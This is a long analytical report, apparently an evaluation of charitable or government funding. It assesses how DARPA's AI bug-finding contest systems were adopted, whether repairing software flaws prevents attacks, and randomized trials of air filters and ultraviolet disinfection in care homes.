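All seven teams published their code, but by March 2026 the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams", according to Chin, Kim and colleagues in *OSS-CRS*. Most of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which helped build the winning system, Atlantis. They had a replacement to promote, but they were also criticizing their own university's work. After examining all seven codebases, they identified three barriers to outside use.

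The most obvious problem with using the systems after the contest was that they depended on the contest's set-up on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The organizers shut down that set-up after the final. One of the systems, Atlantis, needs more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.

Every team had also built its own version of the same supporting services, such as those that limit spending on AI models or test a patch. When a model provider changes how its service works, each team has to update its code separately.

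The third barrier was that nobody could separate the parts of each system. If Atlantis is better at finding flaws and Buttercup is better at patching them, a user who wants both strengths has to rebuild part of one system inside the other.

"Largely unusable" may be a little strong for some of the systems. Chin and colleagues' own comparison lists standalone versions of three, including Buttercup, and instructions for running a fourth locally. The other three could run only in the cloud, so they had not even reached the installable stage.

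The replacement, OSS-CRS, is a framework that runs these systems on an ordinary server. The user supplies a project and one settings file, then runs three commands to prepare the bug-finding system, build the project, and start the search. OSS-CRS limits how much each system can spend and passes findings between them, so one system can patch a flaw that another found. It works with the more than 1,000 projects already set up for OSS-Fuzz. For any other project, somebody first has to write the test programs.

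Chin and colleagues moved three parts of Atlantis to the new framework, each of which took between one and slightly more than four person-days. They then ran Atlantis on eight projects for up to 24 hours each, with a budget of $50 for AI models per run. It found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. When they wrote, maintainers had fixed three of the 10, confirmed one, and not yet responded about the other six.

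Building the framework must have taken much longer than a few days, but it surely cost little compared with the $29.5 million in prizes. DARPA could have limited the final prizes to systems that an outsider could install on an ordinary server. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that future contests include a track with limited resources and plan deployment with open-source communities.

OSS-CRS joined OpenSSF in April 2026, and FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system, has also joined. Both now have a host organization that doesn't depend on a university team staying together. Joining doesn't show that outsiders use them, and Team Atlanta itself found the flaws that OpenSSF cites as evidence of OSS-CRS's success.

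### Ten thousand dollars a flaw

DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes at the final to encourage wider use of the tools. Sabin reported that they would pay it gradually, as teams showed that critical infrastructure organizations were using the tools. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* also reported that teams would have to show they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects. A prize for proven adoption would have been unusual and very useful to an evaluator.

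Teams could earn the prize money for something easier than getting a water company or hospital to run their tools. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that DARPA had approved teams' proposals to examine important open-source packages, and tracked how they dealt with the maintainers. By the time the scheme ended in March, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA may not have changed the rules, since its original announcement referred only to software relevant to critical infrastructure, a looser test than the one reporters described.

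DARPA paid out $830,000. According to Cybersecurity Dive, each team could earn up to $200,000, with a maximum of $10,000 per project, but the second limit probably applied to each vulnerability. Even 40 projects at $10,000 each would total only $400,000, while 83 payments of $10,000 total exactly $830,000. If the limit was per vulnerability, a team needed 20 qualifying vulnerabilities to earn the maximum, and the average team had about 12.

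The contest's prizes came to more than $350,000 for each of these 83 flaws, but the contest was meant to produce tools that would keep finding flaws for years. Its value therefore depends heavily on what the teams and others do with the tools next.

### From a finding to a fix

Several teams have kept searching. Woeste's figures for two of them show how much the count depends on the stage being counted.

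| Team | Found | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | 62 in 26 projects | 43 (69%) | 36 (58%) |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 in 16 projects | 17 (68%) | 9 (36%) |

FuzzingBrain's supporters could accurately cite either 62 vulnerabilities or 36. The other 26 may include both false alarms and reports that volunteers haven't had time to deal with. Maintainers had confirmed nearly the same share of Team Atlanta's findings and were working on eight more fixes, so its lower share of fixes doesn't mean that its findings were worse. A fairer comparison would count the fixes made within, say, 90 days of each report.

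A third finalist, 42-b3yond-6ug, has found 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 in other software. Adding any of these counts to the 83 from the follow-up prizes could count the same flaw twice.

The teams have also had to learn how to approach maintainers, many of whom are tired of poor AI-written reports. The curl project closed its bug bounty after such reports overwhelmed its reviewers, as Chin and colleagues note. In OpenSSF's podcast, Jeff Diecks says that the maintainers of CUPS, a printing system, were grateful for FuzzingBrain's patches and tests. Other projects thought it too aggressive for a stranger to begin by submitting an AI-written patch. A group of former competitors suggested starting with a report that explains the evidence, with the patch attached for the maintainers to consider. OpenSSF and OSTIF plan to keep having people check findings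 before they reach maintainers, which makes good fixes more likely but requires continued funding.

Even after maintainers accept a patch, hospitals may take more than a year to install it.

### Few hospitals and utilities have signed up

DARPA has tried to introduce the teams to the organizations the contest was supposed to help. By the final, the organizers were meeting regularly with more than 40 government agencies, according to Sabin. DARPA has since briefed several councils that represent infrastructure sectors, including the one for health.

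The direct results are modest. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organizations to look for vulnerabilities. Some organizations did not understand how an AI system would work with their equipment, and others believed their own security staff were enough. A third group was interested but couldn't get permission, and Nighswander said this red tape had been the biggest limitation so far.

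Theori also sells its system, Xint, to other businesses, and Nighswander says this has gone quite well. Infrastructure operators may therefore be slow to adopt it more out of caution than because of any fault in the tool. Because Theori charges for the service, it could publish how many customers renew.

Cybersecurity Dive describes Trail of Bits' work on medical devices as the biggest success so far. The company is looking for flaws in the devices in partnership with the Department of Health and Human Services. Its engineer Michael Brown says the project has fixed many vulnerabilities with the help of healthcare providers and their suppliers, but he gives no number. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system because medical device software usually comes as binary code, which is harder for AI models to read than the source code used in the contest. The contest may well have given the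 company the skills and contacts for the project, but the project doesn't show that anyone is using Buttercup.

Counting agreements also misses organizations that benefit without signing one. A fix to an open-source package can eventually reach a power company through the equipment it buys, even if the company has never heard of Theori. Andrew Carney, the contest's manager, sees this as a way to provide value now and start conversations with the operators. This makes the indirect route from patches to products more important than the direct one, but nobody has published figures on how many machines have received fixes this way.

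### What did the contest bring forward?

In early 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding vulnerabilities that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. OpenAI had a similar tool. Both companies had supported the contest, but they had such strong commercial reasons to develop these models that they would surely have done so without it. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether DARPA's money made much difference.

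Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA office responsible for the contest, told reporters that it had fundamentally changed the understanding of what was possible in finding and fixing vulnerabilities automatically. Carney told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had not expected a technical miracle that was also economically feasible. Nighswander was unimpressed by the excitement over Mythos because Theori had been "living in" that world for a while. Former competitors, who have an obvious interest in promoting their tools, also argue that these are far cheaper than commercial models, on which a company might spend $50,000 or more and get little useful information.

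The contrary view is that much of the tools' success came from better AI models and would soon have come without a contest. Every finalist's three most-used models came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues also tested how many of the planted flaws could be handled without the teams' inventions. Fuzzing, an established technique that runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see what makes it fail, found 34 of the 63 flaws without any AI model. Given proof that each flaw existed, Claude Code wrote correct patches for 33. A system that applied such standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

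This test shows that the contest's tasks were easier than the headline figures suggest, but it doesn't show that the teams added nothing. The organizers deliberately made some flaws easy to find so they could test patching. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, and the best teams' patches were wrong much less often than Claude Code's. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods combining AI models with traditional analysis will remain useful, because models on their own still make things up and give inconsistent results. They also expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, so some of the teams' engineering may not be needed for long.

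The contest's head start in technical ability was probably less than a year. The final took place in August 2025, and commercial models could do comparable work by the following spring. The advantage lasted longer for people without access to those models. By November 2026, the security firm Forescout had used AI to find 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours in software that connects devices to networks, which it estimated would have taken nine months without AI (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). If Forescout learned from the contest's published code, the contest deserves some credit for those findings.

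A technical lead prevents harm only if people use it, and outsiders could hardly run these systems for most of the months they were ahead. The clearest benefit from that period is the work DARPA paid the teams to do themselves. Commercial tools might have found many of the 83 flaws eventually, but even with a capable model, someone has to decide to examine a neglected package and persuade its maintainers to accept the patch.

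An evaluator could reduce the uncertainty fairly cheaply by running a current commercial model, with a similar budget, on the versions of the software from before the 83 fixes. The model's training data may include the fixes, so the result would be an upper limit on what the model could have found without them. The evaluator could also find out what happened to the teams that narrowly missed the final. If two or three of them released comparable systems without the $2 million, the prizes made less difference than they seem to have made.

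### Which links have evidence?

The evidence is good on spending, the flaws found in the final and the release of the code. The evidence on fixes is fair. Maintainers have publicly accepted dozens of patches, but the counts overlap and come mostly from the teams and organizations that support them.

The published accounts don't give the number of outside organizations that routinely run any of the seven systems, the share of hospital and utility equipment that has received the resulting patches, or the number of attacks prevented. Whether more repairs make attacks less likely would need to be studied separately. DARPA could find out how many organizations use the systems by asking the seven teams for a list of outside users each year, and could make future payments depend on the reply.

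## Does fixing more software flaws make attacks less likely?

By March 2026, the teams from DARPA's contest had found 83 vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. The value of repairing them depends on how many other flaws remain and whether attackers would have found these. A count of repaired vulnerabilities is a proxy measure, something evaluators can measure in place of the outcome they care about, which here is fewer or less damaging attacks.

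Counting known flaws can make software look less secure when it is improving, since a project may have few known flaws only because nobody is looking for them. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016, OpenSSL's developers were making three times as many changes a month, had simplified the code, and had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Anyone who judged OpenSSL by its number of known flaws would have thought it was getting worse.

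### Is the supply of flaws running out?

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) questioned whether searching for flaws did any measurable good. When a researcher reports a flaw and the software's maker publishes a fix, the announcement also alerts attackers, who can then break into machines without the fix. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker finds it too.

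Suppose attacks after a flaw is announced would cost $10 million, and an attacker who found the flaw first would do another $2 million of damage in secret. Reporting the flaw then costs $10 million for certain. Not reporting it has an expected cost of $12 million multiplied by the chance that an attacker finds the flaw, so reporting is better only if that chance is above 83%.

Rescorla estimated the chance that two people would find the same flaw from how quickly programs run out of undiscovered flaws. If the supply is nearly endless, two people will seldom find the same one. He took 1,391 flaws from a US government index of vulnerabilities, all in programs with at least 20 flaws, and used the release date of the earliest affected version to estimate when each flaw first appeared. The rate of discovery did not clearly fall over the life of any of the four operating systems he examined, including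 Windows NT 4.0, which had 111 flaws. When he grouped flaws by the year they appeared, the rate clearly fell only for those from 1999. Even the analysis most favourable to flaw-finding implied that people would need about 2.5 years to find half of the flaws.

Rescorla thought his data were in poor shape and did not claim to have proved that finding flaws is useless. He recommended moving some effort from finding flaws to installing fixes faster. His doubts mainly concerned routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. He thought research on finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile, and much of DARPA's funding went to such research.

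In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with better data from one free operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers prioritize security and publish every change to the code. The index often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, which made old flaws look new. Ozment and Schechter instead traced each of 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, to the release that introduced it.

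Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began in May 1998. People reported 58 of these older flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. (These add up to 86, and the paper does not explain the difference.) The drop was unlikely to be due to chance. A statistical model suggested that people had found about 68% of the older flaws by the end of the period, which would leave roughly 42 undiscovered.

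The supply of flaws was therefore shrinking, but slowly, and the study had chosen OpenBSD partly because its developers worked so hard on security. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how hard people were searching for flaws, so waning interest could explain some of the fall. Newer code introduced 53 of the 140 flaws. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a follow-up by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of the web browser Firefox. It found that both became less vulnerable with age, although today's developers do not necessarily write safer code.

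Together, the later studies make Rescorla's worst case, an endless supply of flaws, unlikely for old code that people keep examining. A grant to repair such code can have a lasting effect. But in a program that changes every week, developers may add flaws as fast as the grantee removes them.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The Heartbleed flaw went unnoticed for about two years before researchers at Google and at a Finnish company found it independently, within days of each other. If such close discoveries were typical, most repairs would remove a flaw that an attacker was about to find. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often different people independently find the same flaw.

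*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, nearly all of them serious. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party reported it between the first report and the public announcement. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, had access to a rare private collection of about 200 flaws that came with working attack code and had been unknown to the software's makers. According to CyberScoop, they estimated that outsiders discover 0.87% of such a collection within 90 days, 5.7% within a year and 40% within 14 years.

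| Flaws studied | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|
| Android | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 2 of 57, or 3.5% |
| RAND's private collection | 5.7% within a year |

Both methods have limitations. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. If an attacker found one of these flaws and kept it secret, RAND could not count it, so its figures may be too low.

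Herr and colleagues relied on flaw reports from people who often search the same popular programs with similar tools. The counts also depend on how software companies keep records. The first version of the study, which Naked Security covered, gave a range of 15% to 20% a year from more than 4,300 flaws. Herr and colleagues lowered the range after finding that Google's own testing system had generated many of the apparent duplicates in Chrome.

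An evaluator needs to know how many of the repaired flaws attackers would have found, and neither study measured that. As a rough guide, somebody else would have found about 5 of the 83 flaws within a year at RAND's rate and about 18 at the Android rate. The rest might still have mattered later.

A low rediscovery rate has two possible explanations, according to Ablon's slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. Flaws may be so plentiful that removing one hardly helps, or so hard to find that few people will discover the same one. An evaluator therefore needs some idea of how many flaws there are.

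### What 83 repairs are worth

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, an attacker needs only one, and each flaw has the same chance of being found on any day of searching. The average time to find the first flaw is then inversely proportional to the number left. If that average is 100 days, fixing 83 flaws raises it to about 109 days (100 × 1,000/917).

If the program had only 100 flaws, the same 83 repairs would leave 17. A search that took 100 days before the repairs would take 588 days afterward.

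This calculation assumes that the attacker searches equally hard before and after, that developers add no new flaws, and that every user installs the patches. It also ignores other ways to break in, such as using stolen passwords. The least realistic assumption is that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 flaws are each 50 times as likely to be found as each of the other 900. Repairing 83 of the easy-to-find flaws would make the search 3.4 times as long, while repairing 83 of the others would lengthen it by only 1.4%. A tool that finds obscure flaws may therefore impress other researchers but improve security less than one that removes obvious flaws.

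The 83 real flaws were spread over more than 30 projects, an average of fewer than three per project. None of the published totals includes an estimate of how many flaws those projects still have.

A funder could roughly estimate how many flaws a program has by paying two teams to search it separately, a method ecologists use to count fish. If one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. If only one flaw is on both lists, the estimate is 1,200. If the teams use similar tools or find mostly easy flaws, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Even so, the difference between 100 and 1,200 is large enough to help the funder decide whether to pay for more searching.

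### When both sides have AI

These estimates of rediscovery come from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person a lot of work. AI makes the search easier for everyone, and if attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws.

That would strengthen the case for repairs. In the $10 million example, if an attacker has a 90% chance of finding the flaw, the expected cost of not reporting it rises to $10.8 million, so reporting becomes the better choice.

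A little direct evidence suggests more overlap. In 2026, OpenAI's security tool independently found the faulty code behind four of six vulnerabilities that the makers of dnsmasq, a common networking program, later fixed. But six flaws in one program are too few to establish a general rate, and people had been searching that program unusually hard.

The evidence that people are finding more flaws is much stronger. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security company Qualys in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Tom Gillis of the network equipment maker Cisco told CyberScoop that earlier AI models could not take in the tens of millions of lines of code in older equipment, but new ones can. In May 2026, eWeek's *‘Patch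 Wave’ Warning* (2026) reported that the British cybersecurity agency was concerned AI would expose decades of buried flaws faster than organizations could patch them.

A surge like this could be clearing a finite backlog, or it could be the start of a very long list. To find out, evaluators could run the same model with the same budget every few months on the same code, changed only to fix the flaws already found. If the model finds 50 flaws, then 20, then 5, it is running out of flaws it can find, though a new model may find more.

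AI can also hide the benefit of repairs from anyone who only compares attacks before and after. If defenders repair 83 flaws in the program with 100, but AI makes attackers search ten times as fast, the average search falls from 100 days to 59, so attacks may well increase. Without the repairs, it would have fallen to 10 days.

People disagree about whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Reuters that AI is a "more valuable friend" to defenders. Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warned the White House that AI can help attackers exploit weaknesses faster than many organizations can respond (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Both claims could be true, because the senators' point is about the time needed to test and install fixes. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*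 (2026) found no widely accepted criteria for assessing how well generative AI works for attack or defense, and experts told the agency that organizations share too little data.

### Counting attacks instead of flaws

Attackers exploit few of the flaws that people find. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Reuters that 100,000 vulnerabilities had become public in 2026 and that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about one of the 83 flaws. The true share is higher, because some attacks go unnoticed and others haven't happened yet, but most repairs probably fix flaws that no attacker would have used.

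The best-known public list of exploited flaws is the catalogue that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept since 2021. CISA adds a flaw when it has reliable evidence of real attacks and there is a clear remedy. The list is a useful guide to what to patch first, but it is less useful for counting a grant's successes because a flaw that everyone repairs before the first attack is never added.

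An evaluator can get around this by testing whether a tool finds flaws that later entered the catalogue when it searches old versions of programs from before the attacks began. If it finds 30 of 100 such flaws at a reasonable cost, it can probably find the kind of flaw that attackers use. If the tool relies on an AI model, the test should use only flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

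Another measure is the time between a flaw's announcement and the first known attack on it. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. Those averages exclude flaws that attackers used before a fix existed and flaws they never used. If hospitals take months to install a patch and attackers need days, paying for faster installation may prevent more harm than paying for more patches.

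Insurance claims are a more direct measure of harm because they record losses in money. An insurer also knows how many customers it has, so it can calculate a rate, such as 20 claims a year for every 1,000 policies. Most public lists of incidents have no such denominator, and they can grow just because a new law requires more victims to report incidents. However, claims exclude uninsured organizations and losses too small to claim for, and insurers rarely publish their data in detail.

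### Do organizations that patch faster have fewer incidents?

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed university and industry studies that compared organizations' defences with their later incidents or insurance claims. The two measures that consistently ranked highest were reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach from the internet and, second, installing patches quickly. The patching result supports the idea that repairs prevent harm, but it concerns how quickly organizations install patches, not how many patches are written.

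A correlation like this can easily exaggerate the benefit. Suppose 1,000 organizations have strong technical teams and suffer incidents at a rate of 2% a year, while another 1,000 have weak teams and a rate of 10%. Patching quickly doesn't change either group's rate, but 800 of the strong teams do it and only 200 of the weak ones.

| | Organizations | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch quickly | 1,000 | 36 | 3.6% |
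| Patch slowly | 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% |

In this example, organizations that patch quickly have less than half as many incidents as those that patch slowly, even though patching prevents no incidents. The whole difference comes from the quality of their teams. Researchers can compare organizations with similar staff and budgets, but they can't easily measure a team's competence.

The bias can also make defences appear linked to more attacks, because an organization that has just suffered an attack may buy every defence its insurer recommends. Much of the data comes from insurance application forms, on which a customer may tick "yes" for a defence that covers only half of its computers.

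Results also depend on what researchers count. Microsoft found in 2023 that requiring a second proof of identity at login cut the risk of account takeover by more than 99%. An organization that uses it may see a smaller drop in incidents, because an attacker can still get in through a single old account that lacks it or through a flaw that requires no login.

### Seven years of Android

Google's work on Android, its phone operating system, is one of the few cases where a developer tracked a defence and its effect for years. The defence targets memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Older programming languages such as C and C++ allow these mistakes, while newer ones such as Rust prevent most of them automatically.

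From around 2019, Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in safer languages and left most of the old code alone. It reported 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019, 85 in 2022 and fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Google reported in 2025 that it had dropped below 20%.

According to Google, changing only new code helped so much because flaws are concentrated there. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, as Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD. Once developers stop adding memory-safety flaws, the number remaining falls.

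No comparable version of Android kept using the old languages, and Google introduced other protections over the same years. But the timing is consistent with the change of languages having reduced flaws, and so is a comparison between languages. In 2025, Google estimated that its Rust code had about a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++ code. That estimate rests on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines of Rust. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but a difference that large is very hard to explain by luck or better programmers.

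The total number of Android vulnerabilities fell much less than the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities, because other kinds roughly doubled. Google's percentages imply that the total fell from about 290 in 2019 to 240 in 2022, while other kinds rose from about 70 to 155. They may have risen because Android grew, or because researchers turned to them as memory-safety flaws became scarcer, and attackers can do the same.

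The kinds of flaw that replaced memory-safety flaws seem less dangerous. Google reported in 2022 that memory-safety flaws accounted for 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used over the previous few years. Reducing them should therefore have prevented some attacks, although Google's figures don't show how many.

### When repairs cause the damage

Installing a patch also has drawbacks. Someone has to test it, the system may have to stop during installation, and a bad patch can break something that worked. Rescorla left these drawbacks out of the calculation in 2005 because they would be similar whoever found the flaw first. They matter more as the number of patches grows.

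In mid-November 2026, a series of outages hit the United States within six days. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) describes how Microsoft's email service failed, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide, customers of several large banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and a classified National Security Agency network went down. The companies and agencies attributed the outages to ordinary causes, including a network upgrade, a router and a software release.

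Many people suspected that hackers had caused the tech outages. Starks (2026), in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports that the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary and the FBI's deputy director all told a House hearing on 18 November that there was no evidence cyberattacks had played any part. The officials repeatedly cited patching as a cause, but did not say that AI had found the flaws being patched.

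Senator Mark Warner said that AI was creating enormous pressure to patch vulnerabilities immediately, often all at once, on systems that weren't built for it. The Washington Sun reported that industry and government officials, in briefings to Congress, had blamed patches that fix AI-discovered flaws. Representative Jim Himes said only that it was "possible" that faster patching could cause more frequent outages.

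The outages and the sharp rise in patches are well established, but the link between them was still largely conjecture that week. Reuters described the causes as unclear but said patching was likely a major factor. An explanation such as "network upgrade" doesn't show whether the upgrade was a security fix, let alone whether AI found the flaw it fixed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the incidents were unrelated. His testimony is compatible with Warner's view, because overstretched staff in different organizations could make separate mistakes under the same pressure.

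To settle the matter, investigators would need to know which change caused each outage, why the operator made it, and whether the operator skipped tests to save time. They would also need to check whether there were more outages than usual that autumn, since a few famous ones close together can look like a trend.

An evaluator should subtract this kind of damage from a tool's benefits. In the hospital example, the program prevents $15 million of losses a year at 30 hospitals. If rushed patches cause one extra outage a year at each hospital, and each outage costs $200,000, the damage totals $6 million a year and the net benefit falls to $9 million. The foundation's 40% share of the benefit falls from $6 million to $3.6 million.

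Hospitals should still fix known flaws. Himes called the pace of patching "vital" even while warning about outages. But if attackers use only one or two flaws in every hundred, an operator can install the patches for those flaws at once and fully test the others first. A funder can pay for that testing and ask grantees how many of their patches users later had to remove.

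## Have funded air-disinfection tools been shown to prevent infections?

Air disinfection is easier to test than software repair because viruses, unlike human attackers, don't deliberately work around new defences. Researchers can put devices in some buildings and not in others, then compare how many people fall ill. Several teams have done this in care homes, where infections are common and often dangerous. Two recent randomized trials there found no clear benefit. A randomized trial of far-UVC, the technology that biosecurity funders favour, ended in May 2025, but its researchers do not seem to have published the results.

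### Filters, upper-room lamps and far-UVC

The US CDC's guide *Improving Air Cleanliness* (2024) covers two ways to clean indoor air: filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light.

A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter traps very small particles, including those that carry viruses. A portable unit uses a fan to pull air through the filter, so it can clean a room only as fast as the fan moves the air. Engineers measure the cleaning rate in air changes per hour. A unit that cleans 100 cubic metres of air an hour in a 50-cubic-metre room provides two air changes per hour.

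Conventional germicidal lamps give off ultraviolet light that kills microbes but can injure eyes and skin. Installers therefore aim upper-room lamps across the space above people's heads and rely on air currents to carry microbes up into the beam. Other products put the lamp in a box with a fan and work much like a filter.

Far-UVC has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, and hardly penetrates skin or eyes. Within exposure limits, it can shine on a whole room while people are in it, so it can treat the air between two people talking, which a filter in the corner can't clean in time. It also seems to disinfect air much faster. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites a chamber test in which far-UVC killed airborne bacteria at a rate equivalent to 35 to 184 air changes an hour.

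Far-UVC produces ozone, which can irritate the lungs. Longview Philanthropy notes that all estimates of the health effects of extra indoor ozone go back to a single 2016 paper about outdoor ozone.

### From a test chamber to a bedroom

*High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) cites a manufacturer's test in which a HEPA unit removed more than 99% of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes, equivalent to about 14 air changes an hour. In the care homes studied, the bedroom units ran on the quietest setting and cleaned 60 cubic metres of air an hour. In a 15-square-metre bedroom with a 2.4-metre ceiling, that is 1.7 air changes an hour, and the filter alone would take about two and three-quarter hours to remove 99% of the particles.

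Even a device that cleans the air quickly prevents infections only if it is running when an infected person is in the room. Other people must also be catching the disease from air that has drifted across the room, rather than by touch or from someone's face a metre away, and they must be catching it there rather than in rooms without a device.

Medical researchers distinguish a tool's efficacy, the share of harm it prevents when people use it properly, from its effectiveness, the share it prevents in ordinary conditions. A tool with high efficacy can have almost no effectiveness because, in ordinary conditions, some units are too small, badly placed or unplugged.

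### Which steps the grants test

Philanthropic grants for far-UVC have mostly paid for research on the steps between chamber tests and use in buildings. In June 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $3.2 million over three years for research led by David Brenner at Columbia University. According to Good Ventures' *Columbia University — Far-UVC Sterilization Research*, the work would include direct measurements of disease transmission and tests of how well the light kills microbes.

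Good Ventures' *University of Pretoria — Far-UVC Study* describes a February 2025 grant of $754,525, running until early 2027, for a study of how much far-UVC is needed to stop tuberculosis from spreading from human patients to guinea pigs. The study is closer to real life than a chamber test because the bacteria come from sick people and the researchers count infected animals instead of dead microbes.

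In October 2025, the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity announced awards of about $1 million to two teams under a programme called EXHALE. One went to Josh Santarpia at the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC). UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025) says the grant is to evaluate the "real-world effectiveness" of far-UVC, but the centre's own list of projects describes a narrower study of how the light affects influenza and SARS-CoV-2 in aerosols that people produce. That study would still be useful, because a virus in a droplet of saliva or mucus may be harder to kill than one in a laboratory spray. EXHALE was due to report in mid-2026, but neither team seems to have published results by early December.

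Open Philanthropy also recommended $165,000 in 2023 for an event where several dozen experts would draw up a research agenda for far-UVC. These grants total about $5.1 million. Their public descriptions include nothing about counting infections among people in ordinary buildings, and other funders have paid for much of that work.

### What happened in the care homes

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of conventional ultraviolet units in four South Australian care homes. The researchers divided each home's communal areas into two matched zones. In each cycle, the units ran in one zone for six weeks while those in the other stayed off, and after a two-week gap the zones swapped. The trial ran for seven cycles, from August 2021 to November 2023. It used both lamps that shone at the ceiling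 and fan-driven purifiers, though some news reports described only the lamps.

Hay and colleagues randomly assigned 48 English care homes to receive portable HEPA filters for a winter and 47 to carry on as usual. Four homes dropped out, leaving 91. Each home with filters had up to five in communal rooms and one in each of up to 16 bedrooms. Staff recorded residents' symptoms every day.

Kristensen and colleagues compared 12 Danish care homes over six months. One had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms, another had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. The researchers did not assign the homes at random and counted only hospital-treated infections.

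| Trial | Devices | Infection rate compared with no devices | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Ultraviolet units in communal areas | 0.91 | 0.77–1.09 |
| Hay and colleagues | HEPA filters in communal rooms and bedrooms | 0.92 | 0.64–1.33 |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC in common rooms | 0.12 | 0.04–0.34 |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC in common rooms and bedrooms | 0.69 | 0.23–2.07 |

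A figure of 0.91 means 9% fewer infections. In the Australian trial, there were 3.81 infections per zone per cycle with the units on and 4.17 with them off. In the English trial, residents with filters in their bedrooms had 0.99 infections each per winter, and similar residents in the other homes had 1.04.

The two randomized trials had very similar results. Both are compatible with no effect, but neither shows that the devices are ineffective. AirQualityNews' *Air filters fail to reduce infections in care homes, trial finds* overstates the English result, which is also compatible with a 36% cut. Both teams designed their trials to detect a halving of infections, and Hay and colleagues acknowledge that a worthwhile reduction, such as 25%, remains possible. Combining the two results is crude because the devices differ, but it gives an estimated 9% cut, with a range from a 22% cut to a 7% rise.

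The 88% reduction in one Danish home is much larger but much less reliable. Each far-UVC group had only one home, so anything unusual about that home could look like an effect of the lamps. For example, the home with the 88% reduction cleaned its common rooms daily, which only one of the ten comparison homes did. The home with far more lamps had a much smaller reduction, the opposite of the expected pattern if the lamps were responsible. The infection count also included urinary infections, which usually come from a patient's own bacteria. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with UV Medico, which makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call their results preliminary and say the pattern suggests bias, chance or both.

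Results for ultraviolet light inside air-conditioning systems are also unclear. *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities*, a 2026 review, describes a before-and-after study of 81 nursing homes. After installation, weekly Covid-19 cases fell by 1.69 per 1,000 residents, but chance could explain the difference, and the death rate did not change.

### The 12% that came later

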